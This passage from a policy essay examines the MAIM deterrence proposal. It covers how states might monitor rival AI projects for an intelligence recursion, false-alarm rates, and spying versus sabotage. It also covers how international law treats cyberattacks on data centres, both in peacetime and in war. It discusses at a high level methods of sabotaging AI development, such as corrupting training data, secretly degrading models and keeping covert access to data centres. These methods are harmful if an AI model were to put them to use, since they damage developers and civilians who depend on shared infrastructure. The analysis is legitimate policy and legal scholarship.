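The work is also spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in America that develop frontier models, and others in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese ones have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens almost without restriction. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, but American analysts can study these only once they are finished. The problem is probably smaller than the number of laboratories suggests, because with present methods only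 the few developers with an enormous number of processors could attempt the kind of recursion Hendrycks describes.

Arnold also worries that spying on an AI project could itself start a dispute. A spy who reads a laboratory's plans to learn how advanced its project is can also use them to catch up, and the laboratory cannot tell which the spy intended. It will respond by becoming more secretive. Its government might also spread false information to make the project look less advanced, and so a less attractive target for sabotage.

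Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM, because states would misread one another's projects even without a doctrine of deterrence. This is partly right, but under MAIM states also keep an attack ready, and a misreading does more harm when it can lead to sabotage within the same week.

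### How much time a recursion would leave

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, thinks the line comes too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. He argues that even if it took months, a state that waited until AI systems were doing the research would be reacting at the last possible moment. His colleagues Barnett and Scher say rivals must detect the work and respond to it in less than the "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

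Suppose spies need six weeks to notice a recursion, analysts need three to confirm it, leaders need one to decide, and the cyber command needs four to regain access it has lost. The attack comes after 14 weeks. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the attacker has 38 weeks to spare and can try again if the first attempt fails. If the recursion takes three months, or 13 weeks, the attack comes a week too late. If the command had kept its access, it could attack after ten weeks, with three to spare.

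Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections agree with their estimate of months to years. A year or more would probably give rivals enough time, but three months might not, especially if the first attack only interrupted the work. Delaney also thinks a takeoff of months to years would give China time to notice, and he would be surprised by a sudden jump, since progress so far has been fairly steady. He adds that a very slow takeoff would also weaken the case for sabotage, because the leading state might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. These are all forecasts, since nobody has seen a recursion run its course.

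### Earlier and vaguer red lines

A developer could also approach the line too gradually for anyone to say when it had crossed. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes what it wants in pieces too small to justify a response. Each new AI model will help researchers a little more than the last, and no single increase will look like grounds for an attack. Delaney similarly argues that the United States could keep adding processors and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China a clear occasion to intervene.

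Governments could draw the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, before anyone uses them for it. But such abilities usually arrive as part of general progress, so a developer that trains a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher too, even if it didn't intend to. Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after training. An appendix to the original MAIM paper lists highly sophisticated cyberattack as a critical capability, alongside expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. If that were a red line, the OpenAI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network would arguably have crossed it, and no government has publicly treated them as a reason for sabotage.

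Abecassis would prefer to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of processors in data centres, which outsiders can monitor much more easily than research. He accepts that such a line would delay useful AI along with the dangerous kind. It would also be hard to introduce now, since the United States and China would have to give up data centres they have already built.

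Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried about vagueness. They compare a red line to laws that require people to act reasonably, which influence behaviour without listing every offence. But under those laws a court decides afterwards what was reasonable, and its decision binds both sides, whereas between two great powers the one with the prepared attack would decide for itself. Delaney offers a closer parallel. It is unclear exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian jet, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. A jet that crosses a border appears on radar, though, so the two sides agree on where it was.

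Hendrycks and Khoja recommend regular talks. They also expect inspections to make the line clearer and to let states enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

### How often an alarm would be false

Arnold imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead in AI, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. Even with quite good monitoring, analysts would often make this kind of mistake if dangerous projects were rare.

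Suppose that 5 per cent of projects cross the red line, and that monitoring flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 40 of the 50 that cross the line and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be true, and ten dangerous projects would go unnoticed. There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier AI projects in the world, but an agency that reviewed 20 of them every week would make about 1,000 judgements a year.

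| Assumption | Share of alarms that are true | Share of dangerous projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 80% |
| Only 1% of projects cross the line | 7% | 80% |
| Monitoring flags 1% of harmless projects instead of 10% | 81% | 80% |
| Two independent checks must both raise the alarm | 77% | 64% |

Requiring a second check considerably reduces false alarms, but the state will also miss more of the dangerous projects. The second check has to be independent of the first. If two agencies rely on the same intercepted message, they will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one report.

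A government might rationally attack even if most alarms were false. Let L be the harm from ignoring a real recursion and C the harm from sabotaging a harmless project. With 40 real alarms for every 95 false ones, attacking on every alarm does less harm than ignoring them all if 40 × L is greater than 95 × C, or L is more than about 2.4 times C. If the attack works only half the time, L must be more than about 4.8 times C. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would mean total domination will put L very high. That belief makes its threat of sabotage credible, but also makes it readier to act on poor evidence. C, however, includes the chance of starting a war with a nuclear power, and a cautious leader might think that risk large enough to justify waiting for a second check.

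### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had produced with the help of AI, was wrong. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

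Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises CNN's account of how it happened. The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

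One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN did not trace the error to a particular deadline, although there is little time to reconsider when a ship is under way during a war. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports officials' complaints that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence quickly, and that there is no single set of standards for checking the tools' output. Several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools.

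The officers who planned the interception apparently did not know that a chatbot had merged the sources. Public records and intercepted signals would have seemed to confirm each other independently, when one program had produced the agreement. The same thing could easily happen with an AI project, where analysts would have to combine satellite images, chip purchases and fragments of intercepted conversation.

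Somebody did catch the error in time, which counts in the military's favour. But officials could check the claim against other information about the cargo, and a boarding party would have learned the truth by searching the hold. There is no equivalent of a cargo manifest for what a laboratory's AIs are doing, and disabling the data centre would not reveal whether the suspicion had been correct. The American armed forces have an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it remains unclear whether commanders used it before the strikes on Iran. A president considering an attack on an AI project would have good reason to insist on target vetting.

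### Spying on a project or sabotaging it

The best evidence about a project would probably come from access to the developer's own systems, and a cyber command might need the same access to attack them. An attack usually ends that access, because the developer looks for the cause and removes the intruder. The attacker then loses this source of intelligence just when it wants to know whether the sabotage worked and whether the developer is starting again.

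The Washington Post described a dispute of this kind in 2010. The CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up an online forum to watch extremists. In 2008 American commanders came to believe that the extremists were using it to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. Military specialists took it down over the objections of the CIA, which lost a source of intelligence.

An agency with one good source inside a foreign laboratory would have a similar reason to ask for more time. Waiting would also improve the evidence, but the state might lose the access it needs for the attack first. If each access has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month, a command that waits three months has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of still having it. A state with two accesses could watch through one and attack through the other, though a developer that had just lost a data centre would search all its systems and might find the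 remaining access. Secretly degrading a model would let the state keep collecting intelligence for longer, since the developer might not know to look for an intrusion.

Even a public accusation can expose an intelligence source. In 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. This revealed little about how the United States gathered intelligence, because the Soviet Union already knew about American spy planes. Proof of a recursion would more likely be internal messages or computer records, and publishing those would help the developer find the leak.

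Spying and sabotage also depend on weak security at the laboratory. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to spy and interfere. Delaney suggests that governments that favour MAIM should therefore not protect their laboratories to the highest standard. Such a middle level will probably not last, because when an AI model can cheaply take over a hardened test network, a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter may also be open to criminals.

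### Inspections and how far they have come

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that states will eventually rely less on spies. They propose location verification, which would confirm where AI chips are, and inspections by AI. An AI inspector at a data centre would examine the code and commands there and report only whether the developer was breaking the rules. A human inspector would also learn commercial and military secrets and could take them home. Both governments would still have to trust the AI, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. Inspecting one data centre would also not reveal forbidden work at another.

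Barnett and Scher draw on precedents from arms control. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, countries let one another fly over their territory to observe military activity. States could similarly track the location of all AI chips, or agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could also dismantle some data centres to lengthen breakout times, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Deleting a model that can automate research would be harder to verify, because its owner could hide a copy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further and propose halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

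These verification mechanisms are still mostly plans. Hendrycks and Khoja described the research on verification in September 2025 as "early yet promising", and Barnett and Scher list most of the mechanisms as questions that need study. Location checks seem to be the most advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software for customers that could indicate which country a chip was in. A chip's location does not show whether it is running an AI researcher. No state is publicly known to have let a rival inspect an AI data centre.

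A rival would also have to agree to let the inspectors in. The MAIM paper predicts that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand this. Abecassis calls the argument circular, because a state needs a convincing threat to obtain monitoring but cannot make one about a line it is unable to monitor. He thinks the state might have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which rivals would resist as blackmail. Espionage partly solves the problem, since it gives a state some ability to monitor the line from the start, and an imprecise threat might be enough to win a limited inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. Until rivals accept inspections, governments would have to base their threats on spying alone, which would lead to false alarms.

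## What international law says about preparing, threatening and launching an attack

A state that sabotaged a foreign AI project might have to justify itself to its allies and the UN Security Council without revealing the intelligence behind its decision. Its lawyers would find no treaty written for cyberattacks between states. Governments have not even agreed on when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024). The lawyers would have to rely on older and more general rules:

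- Sovereignty: a state must respect other states' authority over their own territory.
- Non-intervention: a state must not coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy.
- The prohibition of force: under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, a state must not threaten or use force against another's territorial integrity or political independence.

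A single operation can break all of these rules. On the usual view, only the gravest uses of force also count as armed attacks, which entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. The United States holds that lesser uses of force can count too, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a case study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, treats this as a minority view.

The same centre, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, invited the lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), the most detailed account of how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual is not legally binding, and governments' published positions matter more because customary law develops from what states do and accept as legally required. These positions conflict on several points that matter for MAIM.

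### Keeping access to a data centre

International law has traditionally not regulated peacetime spying. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the Tallinn Manual holds that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used may be. The target country can still imprison spies under its own laws.

A military command that keeps access to a data centre for sabotage has a more hostile purpose than a spy, but both intrusions may affect the data centre in the same way. The manual's test for a breach of sovereignty depends mainly on effects, so placing damaging software in a foreign data centre is not in itself a breach as long as everything there keeps working. Canada's position is similar. The Pentagon's chief lawyer said in 2020 that there was no general ban on such intrusions because too few states had treated them as unlawful, and he compared some military cyber operations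 to espionage.

France and China set a much lower threshold for violating sovereignty. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* cites France's view that any unauthorised entry into its systems by another state breaches its sovereignty, and China's 2021 statement lists unauthorised entry among the acts that violate sovereignty. Iran has taken much the same position. Britain has taken the most permissive position, arguing in 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and that no separate rule forbids a cyber operation merely because it infringes sovereignty.

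If China's published position is right, the Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon broke international law as soon as they entered American networks. The United States has a weaker legal complaint under its own position, because the hackers are not publicly known to have shut anything down. That position gives Cyber Command room to prepare attacks, but it also protects Chinese hackers who do the same. The European think tank interface describes Volt Typhoon's activity as more aggressive than political espionage but below armed conflict, and warns that international law may not permit a coercive response.

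The American position is also partly unsettled. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024) describes a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote cyber operations were not automatically unlawful, especially if they had little or no effect. He did not specify exactly when one would violate another state's sovereignty.

Secret access to a data centre probably does not break the rule against intervention, because a government cannot be pressured by an intruder it doesn't know about. Such access is also hard to describe as a threat of force, since nobody has communicated a threat. France, however, says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defences could count as a use of force, even without physical damage. A French data centre that ran military AI might therefore have stronger legal protection than one that ran a shopping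 service.

How a command gains access to a data centre could also matter. The Czech Republic considers it a breach of sovereignty when a foreign state's agent conducts a cyber operation while physically present on its territory. An officer who enters the building would therefore be on weaker legal ground than one who gains the same access from abroad.

### Announcing that a project will be disabled

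The leading judicial discussion of threats is an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permitted threatening or using them. The court's opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996) has considerable authority but does not bind states.

The court reasoned that if using force in a given situation would be illegal for any reason, threatening to use it is also illegal. A state may therefore declare that it is ready to use force only if that use would comply with the Charter. No state argued otherwise before the court, including those that relied on nuclear deterrence.

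The court said, as one example, that a state may not threaten force to make another follow, or not follow, "certain political or economic paths". MAIM comes close to this example, because a government that tells a rival to abandon an AI project or lose its data centres is demanding that it leave such a path. The government would reply that it is stopping a military danger.

Some states had argued that possessing nuclear weapons was itself an unlawful threat. The court accepted that possession might suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence requires a credible intention to do so. It said that whether this was an unlawful threat depended on how the state planned to use the weapons. A state that planned to use force only in necessary and proportionate self-defence would not be making an unlawful threat. Preparing cyberattacks could be lawful by the same reasoning, but the nuclear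 powers said they were deterring military aggression, whereas MAIM would deter a rival from developing a technology.

In another part of the opinion, the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence in which its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the wording. Supporters of MAIM could cite this passage, since Hendrycks and his co-authors think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. But the judges were discussing self-defence, so the state would still have to show that it faced an armed attack.

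The court's reasoning applies to threats of force. If a government threatened only to interrupt a training run for a few hours, most states would probably not regard the interruption as force, and Article 2(4) would not forbid the warning. But the MAIM escalation ladder also includes missile strikes, so a rival could reasonably treat even a limited warning as part of a larger threat.

The wording of a warning can also affect whether it is lawful. CCDCOE's *Use of force* collects governments' positions on this. Finland says that a threatened cyberattack could violate the Charter if the threat is "sufficiently precise" and directed at another state. Japan describes a threat as a state indicating that it will use force unless others accept its demands. Under Finland's test, a diplomatic note that names a Chinese data centre and sets a deadline would probably be unlawful if the planned attack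 amounted to force, while a speech that calls uncontrolled AI research intolerable probably would not be. There is therefore also a legal argument for leaving red lines partly vague, which may matter to a government that wants its allies' support.

A state can also break the rule against intervention by issuing a warning, even if the planned sabotage falls short of force. The rule forbids coercion over matters a state may decide for itself, and without a treaty a state may ordinarily decide what research to allow on its territory. An ultimatum demanding a change in that decision looks coercive. Governments often threaten one another with economic sanctions, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo against Nicaragua as a breach of the rule. Sabotage differs from an embargo, which is generally a refusal to trade, because the saboteur interferes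 with machines in another country.

The law therefore worsens MAIM's secrecy problem, because a government's conduct is harder to defend if it announces its threat than if it keeps its access secret.

### Disabling a data centre in peacetime

States mostly agree that they should judge a cyberattack by its effects. If it causes the kind of damage a bomb would, it is a use of force. Israel gives the example of hacking into a foreign railway to make trains collide. An attack that burned out processors or wrecked a data centre's cooling equipment would probably qualify too, even if nobody was hurt.

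States disagree about whether a cyberattack that stops things from working without breaking them could be a use of force. France, the Netherlands and Norway accept that it could be in some circumstances. Ireland counts serious disruption of critical infrastructure as a use of force. Italy calls the question controversial but says that modern societies' dependence on computers might justify a wider definition. By 2022, no victim of a non-destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure had claimed that it was a use of force, according to CCDCOE. Brazil thinks the lack of such claims is a reason for caution about comparing cyberattacks with bombs.

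The legal status of Stuxnet is unsettled, even though it broke machines. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who analyse the sabotage of Chinese AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, note that many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force but that no state has officially said so. Governments may prefer to keep the law uncertain because they want to be able to carry out similar operations themselves.

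A cyberattack can breach a state's sovereignty without being serious enough to count as a use of force. Canada thinks an attack is probably not a breach if the victim only has to restart a computer or reinstall its operating system, but is one if it causes significant harm and forces the victim to repair or replace physical parts. Germany says that some substantial software failures may be enough, and that harm to an especially important company can indicate a breach but does not prove one. Costa Rica says that loss of function can violate sovereignty whoever owns the equipment, which would give a private AI developer's data centre the same protection as a ministry's.

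The table applies these positions to the kinds of damage an AI project might suffer. The entries are estimates, because no court has ruled on such a case.

| Effect on the project | Breach of sovereignty? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| A stop that ends with a restart | Yes for France and China, probably not for Canada | Very unlikely |
| A month's shutdown with no physical damage | Probably, for most states that recognise the rule | Disputed |
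| Erased checkpoints | Disputed | Unlikely unless the wider effects are severe |
| A secretly degraded model | Disputed | Unlikely |
| Destroyed processors or power equipment | Yes | Probably |

The attacks that are easiest to defend legally are therefore often the ones a developer recovers from most quickly. A government might try to make up for the quick recovery by causing many short interruptions instead of one long one, but Canada says that a series of small operations can together violate sovereignty even if none would alone.

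Corn and Jensen are more optimistic about the legal options for sabotage. They consider operations that corrupt the data China uses to train its AI, and conclude that carefully designed ones might slow its progress without breaking any international rule, though they do not advocate them. Their argument applies best to covert sabotage that produces a worse model, and less well to shutting down a large data centre. It also depends on a fairly narrow reading of sovereignty that China and France reject.

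They also think that whether sabotage violates the rule of non-intervention depends heavily on the saboteur's intent. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a choice it was entitled to make, that might be coercion. If a government had publicly threatened to disable a rival's AI project until the rival gave it up, the threat would be evidence of such intent and would make the sabotage harder to defend.

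A data centre's location can add another state to the dispute. If an American company trained a model in the Gulf and China disabled the site, China would also have interfered with the host country's sovereignty.

### Self-defence and the attack on Osirak

A state that breaks one of these rules may still have a legal justification. The target's consent or the Security Council's authorisation would provide one, but a rival is unlikely to consent, and China, Russia and the United States could each veto an authorisation. This leaves self-defence as the main way to justify force.

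Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state can also act against an imminent attack, although they disagree about what "imminent" means. A strict reading would allow the state to strike only when the attack was about to begin. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts preferred a looser test, under which a state could act at its last useful opportunity, provided that the other side was clearly committed to an armed attack.

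The looser test partly fits the case for MAIM. If an intelligence recursion went too fast for rivals to respond, as Abecassis warns it might, its start could be their last opportunity to act. The test fits less well if a recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, since rivals would then have later opportunities. In either case, beginning a recursion does not commit a state to an attack. The state might want cheaper medicines, a stronger economy or protection from other states. Even if it did want better weapons, developing them would not ordinarily give other states a right to attack it.

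Corn and Jensen reach the same conclusion in their article for the Lieber Institute. They find it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. They were writing about AI development in general rather than a race to superintelligence, so evidence that a government planned to use a new system for a first strike could change the answer, but proof that the system was powerful would not be enough.

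The best-known precedent for a preventive attack on a technology programme went against the attacker. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. Twelve days later, all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the raid.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* called Israel's attack on Iraq a "clear violation" of the Charter and told Israel to refrain from such acts "or threats thereof". It recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes, and stated that Iraq was entitled to redress for the damage. These positions would be awkward for a government that had announced a policy of sabotaging foreign AI projects.

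A defender of MAIM could stress two differences from Israel's attack on Iraq. First, Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, and the inspecting agency had testified that the inspections were working satisfactorily. No comparable inspectors could vouch for an AI data centre. Second, Israel used bombs and killed people, whereas a cyberattack might only stop the machines. The lack of inspections would make a rival's fears more reasonable, but the Council based its condemnation mainly on the Charter's ban on force, which applies to states whether or not they accept inspectors. The second difference is a stronger argument, at least if the cyberattack causes no physical damage, because the saboteur might then not need to claim self-defence.

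States have also been less consistent in condemning preventive strikes since 1981. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested and the Council did not condemn the strike. This may show some tolerance for preventive strikes, but it is weak evidence of a change in the law because neither government asked other states to accept or reject a legal argument. Israel stayed silent about the raid for years, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

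Claiming self-defence would also create a practical problem for a state that wanted to keep its attack secret. The International Court of Justice stressed that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and that Article 51 requires states to report it to the Security Council immediately. A government could hardly file that report if it wanted the rival's engineers to mistake the attack for a software fault. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the court said that failing to report might suggest that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

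### Countermeasures and necessity

International law also lets a state break some lesser obligations to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. This is called a countermeasure. If a rival kept sabotaging American data centres, for example, the United States might be able to interrupt some of the rival's networks until the sabotage stopped. The response would have to be proportionate and could not involve force.

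MAIM has trouble meeting the first requirement, an earlier wrongful act by the target. No general rule forbids a state from training a powerful AI model, and Corn and Jensen think that in most cases AI research will not be unlawful intervention. Even stealing a rival's AI secrets may not count as a wrongful act. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to support cyber theft of commercial secrets for competitive advantage, but the prevailing view is that general international law does not ban such theft.

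A treaty would change this considerably. If two states agreed not to begin an intelligence recursion, a state that began one would commit a wrongful act against the other. The injured state could then use sabotage short of force as a countermeasure, normally after asking the rival to stop. The treaty might also allow inspectors to shut down a data centre in specified circumstances, which would make sabotage less necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, but legally it would be better to have the agreement first.

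A state can plead necessity even if the target has done nothing wrong. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. Breaking an obligation must be the only way for the state to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger. Necessity cannot excuse aggression or, on the usual view, other prohibited uses of force.

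The plea of necessity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than self-defence does, because a system that escaped its developers could endanger other countries without anyone deciding to attack them. The danger would certainly be grave, but proving that it was imminent would be much harder. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that necessity let it abandon work on a dam project on the Danube. The judges accepted that a distant danger could be imminent if it was certain enough, but thought Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain and said it had other ways to deal with them. A government that feared superintelligence would face similar questions about disputed forecasts and whether it had tried negotiation.

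The rule about contributing to the danger is a particular problem for the great powers. If the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence, each would have helped create the emergency it cited to excuse its sabotage. A country with no such project would have a better claim, though it would probably be less able to carry out the sabotage.

| Justification | What the state must show | Main difficulty under MAIM |
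|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An actual or imminent armed attack | Building AI is not an attack |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach of international law by the target, and no force in the response | No law forbids the project |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, and no other way to avert it | The danger is uncertain, and the saboteur may have contributed to it |

### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

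Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They say the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive party, and a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that pursuing such dominance could be considered an act of war and that sabotage could be a proportionate response.

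"Act of war" has little legal meaning today. The UN Charter refers to force and armed attacks, and a state can seek overwhelming power without resorting to either. The International Court of Justice said in 1986 that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union by building the atomic bomb first, although Soviet leaders had good reason to worry. A state that built superintelligence and then threatened others with it might well break the law, but only when it made the threat.

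Rehman and colleagues are therefore closer to existing law, although their phrase does not settle the matter. A state defending itself against an invasion also acts unilaterally and coercively, but lawfully. MAIM is hard to defend because the threat comes before any attack by the rival and demands that the rival give up something it is legally free to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a better argument about how norms could change. They accept that few people yet see developing superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Customary law can change if enough states act in a new way and treat it as lawful. A government that wanted this change would have to say openly that such sabotage was legal and accept that the same rule applied to its own laboratories. An American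 president might readily claim a right to disable a Chinese project but be much less willing to accept that China could lawfully disable one in Texas.

No government has publicly taken the position that a rival's bid for AI dominance amounts to an armed attack, and for now the argument is a proposal for new law. It might still win political support from allies, especially if the rival had refused inspections and its project was plainly military.

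### Commercial data centres in wartime

Once states are fighting, a separate set of rules, the law of armed conflict, governs how they fight. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so whether a target is lawful does not depend on which state started the war. A prepared cyberattack launched as part of a war, as in the plans for Nitro Zeus, would have to satisfy these rules.

An attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object such as a data centre counts as one only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian.

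After Iran struck Amazon data centres in March 2026, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explained that a data centre would qualify as a military objective if it stored military intelligence, supported operational planning or ran AI for the armed forces. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to be serving the military or be expected to do so. A data centre also does not qualify just because it once trained a model that soldiers now use.

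Just Security reports that American forces apparently kept using Anthropic's Claude during the campaign against Iran, presumably on Amazon's data centres. A data centre running Claude for that campaign could have been a military objective wherever it stood. A site training a future superintelligence, the project that MAIM's supporters fear most, could have better legal protection than a data centre that already helps an army choose targets. It might remain civilian if nobody could show a military use. The attacker would need good evidence that the army was going to use the model, because a speculative military contribution is not enough.

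The main weakness in Iran's case is a lack of evidence. Its state television claimed that the strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. No public information shows that any army was using these sites. The United States generally requires its cloud contractors to keep government data inside the country or on US bases, so its most sensitive work is unlikely to have been there.

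Just Security considers a definitive judgment of the Iranian strikes impossible on the available facts, but Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes. They say there is too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran, though they warn that those may also have been indiscriminate. Just Security's caution seems justified, because Iran might have had intelligence that it did not publish. Still, Iran's stated reason for the attack is poor evidence that it had identified a military use of the data centres.

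Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a data centre is doing military work. The Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary cloud and its separate secure networks, and The Intercept (2026) observes that military and commercial secrecy make it difficult to know whether a server holds a student's homework or air force research. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, thinks that commercial data centres supporting military AI may become military objectives only in some circumstances. The law requires a judgement about each facility, which makes a general list of corporate targets hard to justify. Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society reports one such threat, made on 31 March, when Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that it would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets".

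### Shared services and civilian data

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Suppose a building has ten halls and an army's targeting software runs in only one. Most lawyers would say the whole building becomes a military objective if an attacker cannot damage that hall without harming the rest. The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

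States disagree about what counts as civilian harm in such a building. Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel the view that destroying the servers in the other nine halls would not count separately, because they are part of a single military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count them and try to spare them. The same attack could therefore be lawful under the American approach and disproportionate under the Red Cross's.

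Both approaches include foreseeable harm elsewhere. If patients will die because a hospital loses its records, the attacker has to take those deaths into account. Inconvenience, such as a day without food-delivery apps, does not count. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service counts when nobody is physically hurt. Bank customers being unable to see their accounts for an afternoon would probably not count, but the same failure might if it lasted long enough for people to go hungry.

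Backups affect both the military advantage of an attack and the civilian harm it causes. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that an attacker must judge the military advantage of destroying a data centre independently of its backups. Just Security agrees that backups do not stop a data centre from being a military objective, but argues that they reduce the advantage to be weighed against civilian harm. If the defending army can move its work to another site in minutes, the attacker may gain very little by destroying the first one. Backups may also reduce civilian harm, but not reliably. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the Gulf strikes seriously impaired two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region at once. A commander who planned to hit several sites together could not assume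 that the remaining sites would keep civilian services running.

Moffet and Travers go further than most of these writers and argue that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, and the civilian services hosted there may include water, transport and hospitals. They cite the view in the Tallinn Manual that even a cyberattack on a mainly civilian data centre would be indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more precise one. Their argument is persuasive for a busy commercial cloud but less so for a remote building that trains models for one developer, because few civilians would notice its loss.

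An attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Just Security suggests that this could mean using a cyberattack to cut off the military's access to a data centre instead of bombing the building. The law then supports MAIM's preference for cyberattacks over missiles, but only if the cyberattack is more precise. Malware that spread to hospitals and shipping companies, as NotPetya did, would harm civilians more than a well-aimed bomb.

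States and experts also disagree about whether data is itself an object, which matters for an attack that erases checkpoints. The majority view in the Tallinn Manual is that it is not, because it is intangible, and Israel agrees. On that view, the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect a civilian developer's model from deletion if the hardware kept working. France considers civilian data protected, so it would treat the deletion much more like the destruction of property. Even if data is an object, not every model would be protected. UNIDIR points out that data in a shared centre might itself be a military objective, and a model that runs an army's targeting system would be an obvious candidate.

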